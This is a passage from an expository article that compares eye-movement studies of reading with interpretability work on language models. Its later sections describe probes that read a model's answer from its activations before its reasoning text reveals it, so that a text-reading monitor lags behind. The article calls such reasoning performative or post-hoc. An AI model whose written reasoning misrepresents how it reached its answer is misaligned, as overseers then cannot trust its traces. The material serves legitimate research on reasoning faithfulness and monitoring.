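| Gaze duration | 40 ms | 34.6 to 44.9 |
| Total viewing time | 47 ms | 35.2 to 59.1 |

Some experiments instead masked the second word to the right of the reader's fixation. Previewing that word shortened first fixation and gaze durations by only about 5 milliseconds each, and both credible intervals include zero. Vasilev and Angele estimate the probability that the effect exceeds 1 millisecond at 87% for first fixations and 77% for gaze duration. For alphabetic languages alone, the figures drop to 70% and 53%. Readers probably benefit slightly from previewing the second word, but the evidence comes from only 11 experiments.

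A small average can also reflect a larger effect that occurs only sometimes. In simulations with E-Z Reader, the reader previewed the next word on 89% of trials and the word after it on 20%. Vasilev and Angele calculate that if the whole saving comes from those trials, each preview of the next word saves about 29 milliseconds (the average of 26 divided by 0.89) and each preview of the word after it saves about 27 (the average of 5.4 divided by 0.2).

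The saving also differs from the time the reader spent on the preview. In those simulations, a preview of the next word lasted 98 milliseconds on average but saved only 29 milliseconds. Adding the saving to the gaze duration therefore does not give the total time the reader worked on "cottage".

### What the mask itself costs

The boundary technique measures the benefit of a preview by subtracting reading times in the normal condition from those in the masked condition, so anything that slows readers down in the masked condition counts as a benefit of the normal one. A string like "fdiuekl" withholds information, but it may also interfere with reading.

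Suppose readers look at "cottage" for 284 milliseconds after a normal preview and 324 after a mask, a difference of 40. If they would have looked at it for 314 milliseconds after a neutral preview, one that neither helped nor hindered, then the normal preview shortened the gaze by 30 milliseconds and the mask lengthened it by 10. These numbers are invented because researchers have not agreed on what a neutral preview would look like. One candidate is the real word in a visually degraded form.

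Different masks produce different results. In Vasilev and Angele's analysis, the apparent benefit was smallest when the mask was an unrelated real word, such as "kitchen", and largest when it was a row of Xs. In alphabetic languages, the gap between those two masks was 4.6 milliseconds for first fixations and 10.5 for gaze duration, though the exact figures are uncertain because only six studies used Xs. Neither mask gives the reader useful information about a hidden word such as "cottage", so the gap must come from the masks themselves. Vasilev and Angele therefore use the term "preview effect" instead of the usual "preview benefit".

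*How preview space/time translates into preview cost/benefit for fixation durations during reading* (2013), a reanalysis of an earlier experiment, found evidence of both a benefit from normal previews and a cost from random-letter previews. After a normal preview, a single fixation on the target word was shorter when the eyes had jumped from close by, where readers could see the word better. Distance made no such difference after a preview of random letters, which suggests that the normal preview helped. But the longer readers had spent on the previous word, the longer they then fixated the target, and the gap between the two conditions widened. Fixations lengthened even after a normal preview, so the wider gap must come from random letters slowing readers down more.

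So the subtraction overstates how much a preview helps. But masks would have to slow readers a great deal to explain the whole effect. Readers are also faster with previews that share letters with the target word than with masks that share none, so they clearly begin processing the word before they look directly at it.

Readers can start processing a word before they look at it, but how long they fixate the preceding word may not reveal this. In *Saccades are locked to the phase of alpha oscillations during natural reading*, 38 people read sentences in which the target word was either rare or common. They fixated rare targets longer than common ones, but their first fixation on the word before the target lasted equally long in both cases. A null result from 38 readers cannot rule out a small effect. Still, a researcher could not have told from those earlier fixation times whether the next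 word was rare or common.

### The time available in one fixation

A head start would also solve a puzzle about direct control, the idea that processing a word determines when the eyes leave it. Reichle and Reingold (2013), in *Neurophysiological constraints on the eye-mind link*, asked whether a fixation lasts long enough for this to happen. They collected studies of electrical or magnetic signals from people's brains and noted how soon after a stimulus appeared each stage of processing first had a measurable effect.

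| Stage | Average time after the stimulus appears | Average of the lowest and highest estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The signal reaches the visual areas of the brain | 60 ms | 47 to 73 ms |
| The brain encodes visual features, such as a word's length | 91 ms | 78 to 105 ms |
| Word recognition is well under way, so that rare and common words differ | 148 ms | 127 to 172 ms |

Reichle and Reingold compare these times with a fixation of 240 milliseconds, the average for a rare word that readers fixate once. If 148 milliseconds pass before word recognition is well under way, 92 are left to prepare and start an eye movement. But experiments suggest that this takes 125 to 200 milliseconds, so the fixation would be 33 to 108 milliseconds too short.

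Reichle and Reingold's solution is that readers do much of the work of recognizing a word during the previous fixation. If only 25 milliseconds of recognition remain when the eyes land, and encoding the word's visual features takes 91 milliseconds, then 124 are left for the eye movement, which is almost exactly the lower estimate. They call the 25-millisecond figure arbitrary and use it to illustrate how preview could make the numbers fit.

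Even if readers had finished all the recognition beforehand, 91 milliseconds of visual encoding would leave 149 milliseconds for the eye movement, so a programming time of 200 milliseconds would still be too long. The estimates are also limited because all but one come from tasks that ruled out normal preview, such as deciding whether a string of letters is a word. They mark the first reliable effect in the brain signal, but the process may have started earlier.

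The conflict is less severe if difficulty delays an eye movement that would have happened anyway, as in SWIFT. Reichle and Reingold cite evidence that a signal to hold the eyes in place could work within 20 to 30 milliseconds. The short time available is therefore a strong argument for preview only if recognizing a word triggers the eye movement.

### Dating the first effect of a word's frequency

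Reingold and colleagues produced more direct evidence in 2012 with survival analysis, a method used in medicine to compare how long groups of patients live. A fixation "survives" for as long as the eyes stay still. For each moment after the eyes land on a word, researchers calculate the percentage of fixations that are still going on, separately for rare and common words. The first moment when the two percentages reliably differ is the earliest point at which the word's frequency affected the eyes.

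In an invented example, a researcher records 1,000 fixations on rare words and 1,000 on common ones. After 130 milliseconds, 940 of each are still in progress. After 160 milliseconds, 890 fixations on rare words and 850 on common words remain. Word frequency must have started to affect fixations between those two times. Comparing average fixation times couldn't show this, because a 20-millisecond difference between the averages might come entirely from the longest fixations.

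Reingold and colleagues found that when readers had a normal preview of a word, the first effect of its frequency appeared 145 milliseconds after their eyes landed on it. Reichle and Reingold report that without a preview, the effect appeared more than 110 milliseconds later. By then, after about 255 milliseconds, an average fixation would already be over.

The figure of 145 milliseconds is hard to explain without preview. If programming an eye movement takes at least 125 milliseconds, eyes that left common words at 145 milliseconds were responding to something the brain had registered within 20 milliseconds of landing. But a signal from the eye takes at least about 40 milliseconds to reach the visual areas of the brain, so the information must have arrived during the previous fixation. On a SWIFT-like account, in which a delay can take effect within 30 milliseconds, the brain would have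 about 115 milliseconds to register the word, which is still a little early for most estimates of word recognition. The mask may account for part of the 110-millisecond difference, since it can slow recognition as well as prevent a preview.

Readers can preview a word before they look directly at it, so a short gaze on "cottage" may mean that the word was easy, or that the reader had already processed much of it while looking at "small". The gaze duration is the same in both cases, so only an experiment that changes the preview can distinguish them.

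### Reading a model's answer before the trace states it

Researchers use probes to test whether a language model has a similar head start. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to predict something about the model, such as its final answer. If the probe predicts that answer correctly from activations early in the trace, those activations already contained information about it, even if the text did not.

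Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large models with public weights, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They used two sets of multiple-choice questions with four options each. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. At many points in each reasoning trace, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

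- A probe read the activations up to that point.
- The researchers cut the trace off and forced the model to answer immediately.
- Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which answer the first model was heading for, if any.

The third method, the monitor, measures what the text reveals. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer were both highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, long before the monitor could name the answer. Averaged over all positions in the trace, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88% of the time. A probe trained on random labels was right 28% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, so the best probe was not working out the answers by itself.

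One example was a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B more than 90% before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence hardly changed.

Boppana and colleagues call such text performative. Part of the gap between probe and monitor may come from the monitor's instructions not to solve the question and to answer "N/A" when in doubt. A less cautious reader of the same text would probably have named the answer sooner. But the instructions can't explain why the gap nearly disappeared on harder questions, because they and the monitor stayed the same.

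### How early commitment varies with difficulty

On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the accuracy of the probe and the monitor rose over the trace. A difference of zero means that the text revealed the answer at the same rate as the activations. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227, so about half of the mismatch remained even on hard questions. The probes were also less accurate on GPQA-Diamond, at 68% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS-120B, perhaps partly because the researchers had trained them on MMLU-Redux.

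Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same MMLU-Redux questions, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1 was accurate early in the trace, while the accuracy of the probe for a version with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and rose steeply only in the second half.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found a similar pattern in five smaller models on four yes-or-no tasks. They placed their probe at the last token before the reasoning, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". The table shows the results for one model, Gemma 2 9B. The last column is the probability that the probe gives a higher "yes" score to a random question the model later answers "yes" than to a random one it later answers "no". Guessing would give 0.5.

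| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe score before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether social behaviour is acceptable | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging whether a sentence about sports is plausible | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the written reasoning improved the model's accuracy, the less the probe could predict beforehand. One would expect this if the model works out the harder answers while it writes.

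Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, came to a different conclusion about difficulty. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. Confidence usually rose suddenly rather than gradually. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump after a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. They call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary, because the model's answer rarely changed after it.

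Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the boundary depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. Gemma often reached it after 13 to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%.

The two results may be compatible. Scalena and colleagues excluded every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning. In those cases, the model is most likely to have an answer from the start, and they are probably common among the recall questions where Boppana and colleagues found the largest mismatch. Excluding the easiest questions narrows the range of difficulty, which makes its effect harder to detect. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-20b's traces were more than twice as long when it had been confident of another answer along the way, which suggests that difficulty still has some effect.

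The studies also measure different things. An early commitment boundary doesn't show that the text lagged behind the activations, because the model may first write down its answer in the sentence at the boundary. Everything after it would then be extra checking. To show that the activations were ahead of the text, a study has to compare the two at the same point, as Boppana and colleagues did with their monitor.

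Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognize from activations whether the model had reached its final answer. On mathematics problems like those in the probe's training data, it detected the transition in 92% of gpt-oss-20b's traces and 98% of Qwen's, but only 62% of Gemma's. It rarely identified the exact sentence where the transition occurred.

### Why a readable answer may not be a decision

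A successful probe shows that information about an answer is present. Concluding from this that "the model has already decided" requires a linking assumption, which can be wrong in several ways.

The answer a probe detects early may be tentative. Boppana and colleagues describe a model answering a multiple-choice question about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe predicted option B, which would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to about 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model wrote about how the two versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. Anyone who stopped reading the probe at step 37 would have reported a decision that the model later reversed.

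Such reversals can't be very common on easy questions. When Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and used 68% fewer tokens. But on questions that a model usually gets right, a probe that detects information in the model about which option is correct will also predict the final answer well, even if the model's answer is not yet fixed.

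Experiments by Cox and colleagues show that an early answer can be easy to change. On the anachronism task, their probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly before any reasoning. Yet when they replaced the reasoning with a misleading argument for the opposite answer, all five models changed their answers more than half the time. When they replaced it with an ellipsis, the answers usually stayed the same. The models seem to have kept the early answer by default unless the text contained a reason to change it.

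A probe may also be detecting the next word. Just before a model writes "Paris", its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that word, whether the sentence goes on to accept Paris or reject it. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested for this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They trained two probes on the same activations, taken from the token just before the model named a wrong candidate, when it had not yet mentioned the right one. One probe was trained to predict the candidate the model was about to name, and the other to predict its final answer.

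For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 97% of the time (chance was 23%), and the second was right 22% of the time (chance was 19%). The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it in its conclusion. The probe was right 18% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer, 39% four tokens before, and 86% one token before.

Reading researchers found a similar pattern with the boundary technique, where readers get a clear preview of the next word and very little of anything beyond it. The resemblance may be superficial, because a reader's limit comes largely from the eye, which sees letters less clearly the further out they are. Nothing in a model's design prevents it from computing an answer hundreds of tokens ahead.

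Han and colleagues also report an opposite result. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about 467 MMLU questions, a probe could predict the final answer much better than it could predict the candidate the model was about to name. The two experiments used different models, tasks, positions and probes, so Han and colleagues can't tell which of these differences reversed the result.

The type of probe is one plausible reason. In the puzzle experiment, the probe read the activation at a single token, whereas in the MMLU experiment it could combine activations from the whole trace so far. Boppana and colleagues found that on DeepSeek-R1's traces, a simple probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time, compared with 88% for the probe that combined many tokens. Han and colleagues checked that their single-token probe could detect even a faint artificial answer signal that they had added to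 the activations. But the model's own information about the answer might be spread across many tokens, and their probe could have missed it.

### Planning the end of a line

The clearest example of a model working ahead of its text comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found activation patterns associated with "rabbit" and with "habit", another possible rhyme, at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

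They then changed the activations at that point. When they suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green" instead. The early information was therefore readable and also affected both the last word and the words before it.

Even so, "planned" is a better description than "decided". Two candidate rhymes were present at the line break, and the experiment does not rule out that the model could still have changed its choice halfway through the line. The rhyme was also only a few words ahead, much closer than the answer to a science question at the end of a long trace.

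### Evidence that would show commitment

The boundary technique works because it changes only the information available before the reader's eyes reach a word. The eyes always land on the intact word, so any difference in fixation time must come from that earlier information. A test of early commitment in a model likewise needs to vary the early information while keeping the later information the same.

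In their steering experiments, Cox and colleagues pushed the model's activations along the direction that their probe used to tell "yes" from "no". This often flipped the answer, and more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions did. In one case, the model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then drew the conclusion that the push favoured. These results are good evidence that the direction influences answers. But they do not show that the activations at the colon had already fixed the answer, because Cox and colleagues applied the push at every token the model generated, and it may have changed the answer during the reasoning. In a reasoning model that they also tested, few answers flipped, whether the push was along the probe's direction or an unrelated one.

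The table sets out what three tests at an early point in a trace should find under different explanations of a successful probe.

| Test | The model has settled on the answer | The answer is tentative | The model makes no use of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the model continue many times from the same point | It nearly always gives the same answer | Its answers vary | The test cannot tell |
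| Insert an argument for a different answer | The answer stays the same | The answer often changes | The test cannot tell |
| Change only what the probe reads, and only at that point | The final answer changes to match | The final answer changes unless later reasoning corrects it | The final answer stays the same |

A model would have to pass all three tests before we could fairly say it had "already decided", and the probe would have to do better than one that had only learned to predict the next word. Forcing the model to answer early is not a substitute because, as Scalena and colleagues point out, it pushes the model to commit to an answer it might otherwise have reconsidered.

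The third test is the hardest to carry out. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, tried it on addition with versions of Olmo 3 7B. Using probes, Dalton could tell from the activations whether a column of digits received a carried 1 from the column to its right. Dalton then tried to switch the carry on or off inside the model and checked whether only the intended digit of the answer changed. In 64 attempts, replacing activations with those from a matching problem never produced the expected answer. A method that learns which part of an activation to swap succeeded in 1.6% of cases for one version of the model and 12.5% for another.

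The model may not use the carry information that the probe found, or it may use it in a form spread over more tokens and layers than Dalton changed. Dalton's results don't show which is true, so when a probe succeeds but an intervention fails, we still don't know whether the information affects the answer.

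## Processing that continues after the visible signal has moved on

People who read aloud look ahead of the word they are saying. In the 1970s, some psychologists proposed that silent reading has a similar lag, in which the mind is still processing one word while the eyes are on the next. Much of the evidence for this lag comes from spillover, in which the difficulty of one word affects how long a reader spends on later words.

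Rayner and Duffy (1986) gave an early demonstration of this continued processing in *Lexical complexity and fixation times in reading*. Sixteen people read sentences, including the one about the exhausted steward, in which one noun was either rare or common and everything else stayed the same. The rare and common nouns had the same average length. The table shows average gaze durations on the noun and on the words readers fixated just before and after it.

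| Word | Sentence with a rare noun | Sentence with a common noun | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word fixated before the noun | 263 ms | 258 ms | 5 ms |
| The noun | 330 ms | 243 ms | 87 ms |
| Word fixated after the noun | 296 ms | 259 ms | 37 ms |

Only the noun differed between the sentences, so the rare noun must have caused the extra 37 milliseconds on the next word, about 30% of the 124 milliseconds it added in total. The first fixation on the next word was only 10 milliseconds longer after a rare noun. That difference was not reliable, although the paper's abstract reports that it was. Most of the delay on that word apparently came from extra fixations. All these figures are rough, because the study had only 16 readers and eight pairs of nouns.

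Sometimes a word seems to slow reading only after the eyes have moved past it. Readers spent about as long on "despised" and similar negative verbs as on verbs like "rewarded", but they spent 43 milliseconds longer on the word after a negative verb. That difference was reliable across readers but not across verbs, so a few of the verbs may have produced it.

Rayner and Duffy also tested ambiguous words, as in "He saw the boxer was barking at the cat." In a second experiment, readers spent no more time on ambiguous words with one dominant meaning than on unambiguous ones. The extra time came at the end of the sentence, where the text called for the less common meaning and readers spent 82 milliseconds per character compared with 60. Readers had most likely settled on the dominant meaning and then had to revise it, so the delay probably wasn't caused by unfinished processing. But a researcher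 who measured only the time on the ambiguous word would have concluded that it gave readers no trouble.

### Three words in one fixation

Kliegl, Nuthmann and Engbert (2006), in *Tracking the Mind During Reading*, looked for similar effects in sentences that they did not alter during reading. From the data on 222 readers and 144 German sentences also used to test SWIFT, they took 87,004 cases in which a reader fixated a word exactly once before moving on. They used regression to estimate how much the frequency, predictability and length of the previous, current and next words each affected the fixation.

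| Word | Effect of one step up in frequency | Effect of one step up in predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Previous word | −5.1 ms | −1.6 ms |
| Current word | −4.6 ms | −5.0 ms |
| Next word | −2.5 ms | +1.9 ms |

The steps are on different logarithmic scales in the two columns, so the numbers can be compared only within a column. The frequency of the previous word mattered about as much as the frequency of the word the reader was looking at.

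Averages from a subset of these fixations show how misleading a single fixation time can be.

| | Current word is rare | Current word is common |
|---|---|---|
| Previous word was rare | 228 ms | 210 ms |
| Previous word was common | 204 ms | 199 ms |

Readers looked longer at a common word after a rare one (210 milliseconds) than at a rare word after a common one (204 milliseconds). Ranking the two words by fixation time would wrongly make the common word seem harder. These are raw averages, so other differences between the words, such as length, may contribute to the difference.

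The previous word's effect also depends on the measure. For gaze durations, it was between a quarter and a fifth of its size for single fixations, while the effect of the current word's frequency was almost three times as large. Kliegl and colleagues suggest that readers who fixate a word more than once focus their attention on it, so its neighbours matter less. Rayner and Duffy had found the reverse, with a clear spillover effect in gaze durations and hardly any in first fixations. The two studies differ in language, materials and analysis, so it is hard to say why their results conflict.

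### Leaving the previous word out of the analysis

An invented example shows what happens when a researcher ignores spillover. Suppose a fixation on an easy word normally lasts 200 milliseconds, and a difficult word adds 20 milliseconds to its own fixation and 15 to the next word's. The researcher has 100 fixations on difficult words and 100 on easy ones, from a text where the two kinds mostly alternate, as rare nouns do with words like "the" and "of".

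| Fixated word | Previous word | Number of fixations | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Easy | 80 | 220 ms |
| Difficult | Difficult | 20 | 235 ms |
| Easy | Difficult | 80 | 215 ms |
| Easy | Easy | 20 | 200 ms |

The average is 223 milliseconds for difficult words and 212 for easy ones, so the researcher concludes that difficulty adds 11 milliseconds. This is too low because most of the easy words follow a difficult one and take 15 milliseconds longer as a result. In general,

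apparent effect = 20 + 15 × (share of difficult words that follow a difficult word − share of easy words that follow a difficult word)

Here, that is 20 + 15 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 11. In a text where difficult words cluster, the two shares might be 0.8 and 0.2, and the same mistake would give 29.

Adding a term for the previous word to the regression corrects the error, because the researcher then compares only fixations that follow the same kind of word. Readers fixate a difficult word longer than an easy one by 220 − 200 = 20 milliseconds after an easy word, and by 235 − 215 = 20 milliseconds after a difficult word. A difficult word also lengthens the fixation on the next word by 15 milliseconds, so it adds 35 milliseconds in total, more than three times the first estimate.

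### Unfinished processing or a poorer preview

Even the corrected analysis does not explain where the 15 milliseconds come from. *Eye movements and brain electric potentials during reading*, a later review by Kliegl, Dambacher and colleagues, compares the explanations that SWIFT and E-Z Reader give. In SWIFT, readers may move their eyes from a difficult word before they finish processing it, and continue during the next fixation. E-Z Reader attributes the delay mainly to reduced preview, because attention stays longer on a difficult word and leaves less time to preview the next one. The next word then needs more processing once the eyes reach it, even if the reader has finished with the difficult word.

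Of the two explanations, only SWIFT's has processing continue after the eyes have moved on. Kliegl, Nuthmann and Engbert accept that their results fit both, but one detail favours the preview explanation. In their averages, a word's own frequency made a difference of 18 milliseconds after a rare word and only 5 after a common one. That makes sense if readers preview less of the next word while they are busy with a rare one, and so have more left to do when they fixate it. The version of SWIFT available at the time could not reproduce this pattern.

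Brain recordings provide some evidence that readers continue processing a word after their eyes have left it. When a different group of people read the same German sentences one word at a time, the predictability of a word affected their brain signals about 400 milliseconds after it appeared. Single fixations in the eye-movement data lasted 206 milliseconds on average, so readers' eyes would usually have left the word by then. But showing one word at a time prevents readers from previewing the next word, so in ordinary reading the same effect may come sooner after the eyes land on a word.

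In *Do successor effects in reading reflect lexical parafoveal processing?*, Angele, Schotter and colleagues (2015) say there is limited evidence that readers keep processing a word after looking away from it. The evidence for spillover itself is much stronger, since when Rayner and Duffy changed one noun, the time readers spent on the next word also changed.

### What correlations between words and fixations can show

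Kliegl and colleagues argued from their regression that readers usually process several words at once, and that processing normally lags behind the eyes, not just on hard words. Rayner, Pollatsek and colleagues (2007) challenged this in *Tracking the Mind During Reading Via Eye Movements*. They questioned whether readers spread the recognition of a word over several fixations, whether effects of the next word are widespread, what correlations can contribute to reading research, and whether it was sound to analyse only words fixated exactly once.

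The last objection has some merit. In the German data, words that readers fixated twice while moving forward averaged 8.2 letters, compared with 5.6 for words they fixated once, and were also rarer, so an analysis of single fixations leaves out many of the hardest words. Kliegl and colleagues also reported gaze durations, in which the effect of the previous word was much weaker. Still, single fixations made up 54% of all usable fixations, so they are the most common kind.

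Correlations also make it hard to separate a word's effect from that of its context. Rayner and Duffy could swap "steward" for "student" and keep the rest of the sentence the same. In a large collection of ordinary sentences, rare and common words appear in different contexts, and the text before a rare word may itself slow readers down. A regression can correct only for the differences researchers have measured.

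The eyes can also land on the wrong word. Wang, Inhoff and Radach (2009) note that, according to critics, such misplaced fixations could produce some of the apparent effects of the next word, because a reader who was aiming for that word may already be processing it. Kliegl and colleagues had checked for measurement error by keeping only fixations in which both eyes were on the same word, and their main results held. They conceded that this check doesn't rule out eyes that fall short of their target, but added that a reader who recognizes a word from such a position is still recognizing a word they aren't looking at.

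Kliegl published a reply in 2007. In a later review, he, Dambacher and others suggest three reasons why experiments often fail to find the next-word effects that appear in large collections. The collections cover a wider range of word frequency and predictability, the experiments have less statistical power, and the two approaches analyse different words. Any of these could make an experiment miss a small effect, but none shows that the correlations come from processing the next word.

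Angele and colleagues tested this by combining a regression analysis of ordinary sentences with a mask that moved with the reader's eyes. The mask sometimes hid the word after the one the 128 readers were fixating. When it did, single fixations averaged 241 milliseconds instead of 203. The corrected results appear in Angele, Schotter and colleagues (2016), a *Corrigendum*.

Fixations were shorter when the next word was more predictable, even when the mask hid that word, so the effect can't have depended on seeing it. The relation was not reliably different when the word was visible. Readers may have guessed the word from context, or sentences may be easier to read at points where the next word is predictable. A correlation between fixation length and the next word's predictability therefore does not show that the reader was extracting that word from the page.

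The effect of the previous word also differed between studies. In Angele and colleagues' corrected regression, fixations were longer after more frequent words, the opposite of the German result, but shorter after more predictable ones. Frequent words tend to be predictable, so the regression may not have separated the two effects. Large collections of eye movements are useful for finding patterns in everyday reading, including ones that nobody thought to test in an experiment. To establish that a particular word caused a delay, however, researchers need to change that word and keep the rest of the sentence the same.

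### Information stored at a later token

In language models, the counterpart of spillover concerns place more than time, because the activation at one position may contain information from other words.

In the sentence "The exhausted steward, who had flown all night, sat down," an attention head in an early layer may copy information about "steward" into the activation at the first comma. In a later layer, a head at "sat" may then attend mostly to that comma and so retrieve information about the steward. Someone who assumes that each position still holds only its own token would conclude from the later attention pattern that the model relied on a punctuation mark. This resembles the mistake in the invented reading example, where time spent processing difficult words was attributed to the easy words that followed them.

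The design of these models gives a reason to expect such storage, because no position can draw on later ones. If a model splits "Montgomery" into the tokens "Mont", "gom" and "ery", the activation at "Mont" cannot draw on the letters that follow, and "ery" is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. Similarly, a comma is often the first position after a complete phrase. These positions are therefore convenient for gathering information, but that doesn't show that a given model uses them that way.

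In 2022 and 2023, researchers who traced how language models recall facts found evidence of this kind of storage. They replaced activations one layer and position at a time, and replacing those at the last token of a subject's name affected the answer especially strongly. The models were far smaller than today's leading ones, so the results show that a model can gather information about a name at its last token, but not where a current model keeps a particular fact.

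A correction like the previous-word term would not work for attention patterns. Kliegl and colleagues could limit their regression to the words on either side because readers' eyes move through text mostly in order and a word's effects seem to fall mainly on nearby words. But an attention head can copy information from any earlier position in a single step, and heads in later layers can copy it again.

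### Multiplying attention across layers

A method from 2020 called attention rollout tries to follow information along these routes. Researchers first average the attention weights of all the heads in a layer, which gives a matrix A with one row for each position. Each position also keeps its own vector in the residual stream, so they average A with the identity matrix I, which stands for a position drawing only on itself. Then they multiply the results for all layers:

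rollout = Ãₗ × … × Ã₂ × Ã₁, where Ã = (A + I) / 2

Each row of the product gives an estimate of how much each original token contributed to the final activation at one position.

An invented example has two layers and three tokens: "steward", the comma and "sat". In the first layer, the comma gives 0.8 of its attention to "steward" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, "sat" gives 0.1 to "steward", 0.7 to the comma and 0.2 to itself.

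| Contribution to the final activation at "sat" | "steward" | Comma | "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-layer attention weights alone | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Attention rollout | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

To get the figure for "steward", rollout first averages each layer's weights with the identity matrix. The first-layer weight from the comma to "steward" becomes 0.4, and the second-layer weights from "sat" to "steward" and to the comma become 0.05 and 0.35. The direct route contributes 0.05 and the route through the comma adds 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14, for a total of 0.19. The comma looks seven times as important as "steward" on the second-layer weights alone, but the two are nearly equal in the rollout.

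This is an improvement, but it still uses only the attention weights. If the second-layer head picks up only the part of the comma's activation that came from "steward", then everything it gets from the comma is about the steward, and 0.21 is far too high for the comma. If the head instead discards exactly that part when it computes its value vector, then nothing about the steward passes through the comma, and 0.19 is too high for "steward". The rollout gives the same numbers in both cases because the attention weights are the same.

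Attention rollout averages the heads, which hides the contribution of any single head that carries the relevant information. It also assumes an equal split between attention and the residual stream, although a layer may add a great deal to a vector or hardly change it. It leaves out the feed-forward blocks, which can mix information about several tokens so that it can no longer be neatly divided among them. Attention rollout is therefore better at showing which routes information could have taken than what information moved along them.

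### A lookup that the attention patterns did not show

*Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, a blog post from June 2026, gives an example of information moving without a clear trace in the attention weights. Its author trained a small model to look up values in a memory. The model receives a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1, and the address of one cell, and must output that cell's value.

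The author first tested the model without looking inside it and showed that it was using the right cell. Flipping the value in the addressed cell made the output follow the new value about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other cell changed the output only about 0.5% of the time.

With a small memory, the attention patterns were consistent with the model looking up the addressed cell. One layer gathered the address, and the next gave a large weight to that cell. With a larger memory, the final position put little weight on the correct cell for most addresses, even though the model still gave the right output. Someone who saw only these patterns would probably have concluded that the model wasn't looking up the cell at all.

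The author then traced the value by patching, which means copying activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the addressed cell contains a 1 in the original run and a 0 in an altered run. The author copied the original activation at one layer and position into the altered run and checked whether the output went back to 1. Repeating this across layers and positions showed that the value moved layer by layer from the addressed cell towards the position where the model gives its output.

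Patching did not explain everything. The author expected one particular layer to refine a lookup that earlier layers had started, and later expected each head to handle a different share of the addresses, but the data contradicted both ideas. The post argues that real language models spread such lookups across many heads too, but its evidence comes from a toy model with a single task. This evidence shows that a lookup can be completely invisible in the attention weights, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a large model.

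### Giving credit to a region

Adding up reading times over a larger region avoids some of these errors. In the invented reading example, a difficult word and the easy word after it take 220 + 215 = 435 milliseconds, compared with 400 for two easy words. The 35-millisecond difference is the full delay caused by the difficult word, and it would be the same if the eyes had moved on earlier and 30 of those milliseconds had fallen on the second word. Rayner and Duffy's readers spent 626 milliseconds on a rare noun and the next word together, and 502 on a common noun and the next word. A researcher can attribute the 124-millisecond difference to the noun without knowing whether unfinished processing or a poorer preview caused the delay.

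The region has to be long enough. With "boxer", it would have to extend to the end of the sentence. The other words in the region also have to be the same in both conditions, or differences in their difficulty will affect the comparison.

In the sentence about the steward, a researcher could likewise add the weights on "steward" and the comma and say that the later head placed 0.8 of its attention on that phrase. This is true however the model divided the information between the two positions, but it is still a claim about positions, because the comma's activation may also contain information from earlier in the text. To show that the words themselves mattered, the researcher would have to replace them and see whether the output changes, as was done with the cells in the lookup experiment.

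Reasoning traces raise the same problem. In the greatest-common-divisor example, the model may have computed the remainder of 21 while producing the token "21", or a few tokens earlier while still writing out the division. Readers can't tell which from the text alone. Attributing the computation to the whole line is more reasonable, since 21 first appears there and the next step uses it. Even that remains a hypothesis until someone changes the line and checks what happens to the answer.

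## Visible signals with little processing behind them

During mindless reading, when a reader is thinking about something else, an eye tracker still records many fixations. A model can also produce attention weights and reasoning steps with little processing behind them.

### Eye movements while the mind wanders

Participants in some early studies of mindless reading moved their eyes along strings such as "Zzz zzzzzz zz" as if they were reading. In 1995, one group of researchers argued that these eye movements looked much like those of real reading, which would mean that recognizing words plays little part in guiding the eyes. Others denied the resemblance a year later. Fixations tend to be longer on the strings than on words, but the experiments could not settle the dispute because nobody knows what people are doing when they pretend to read.

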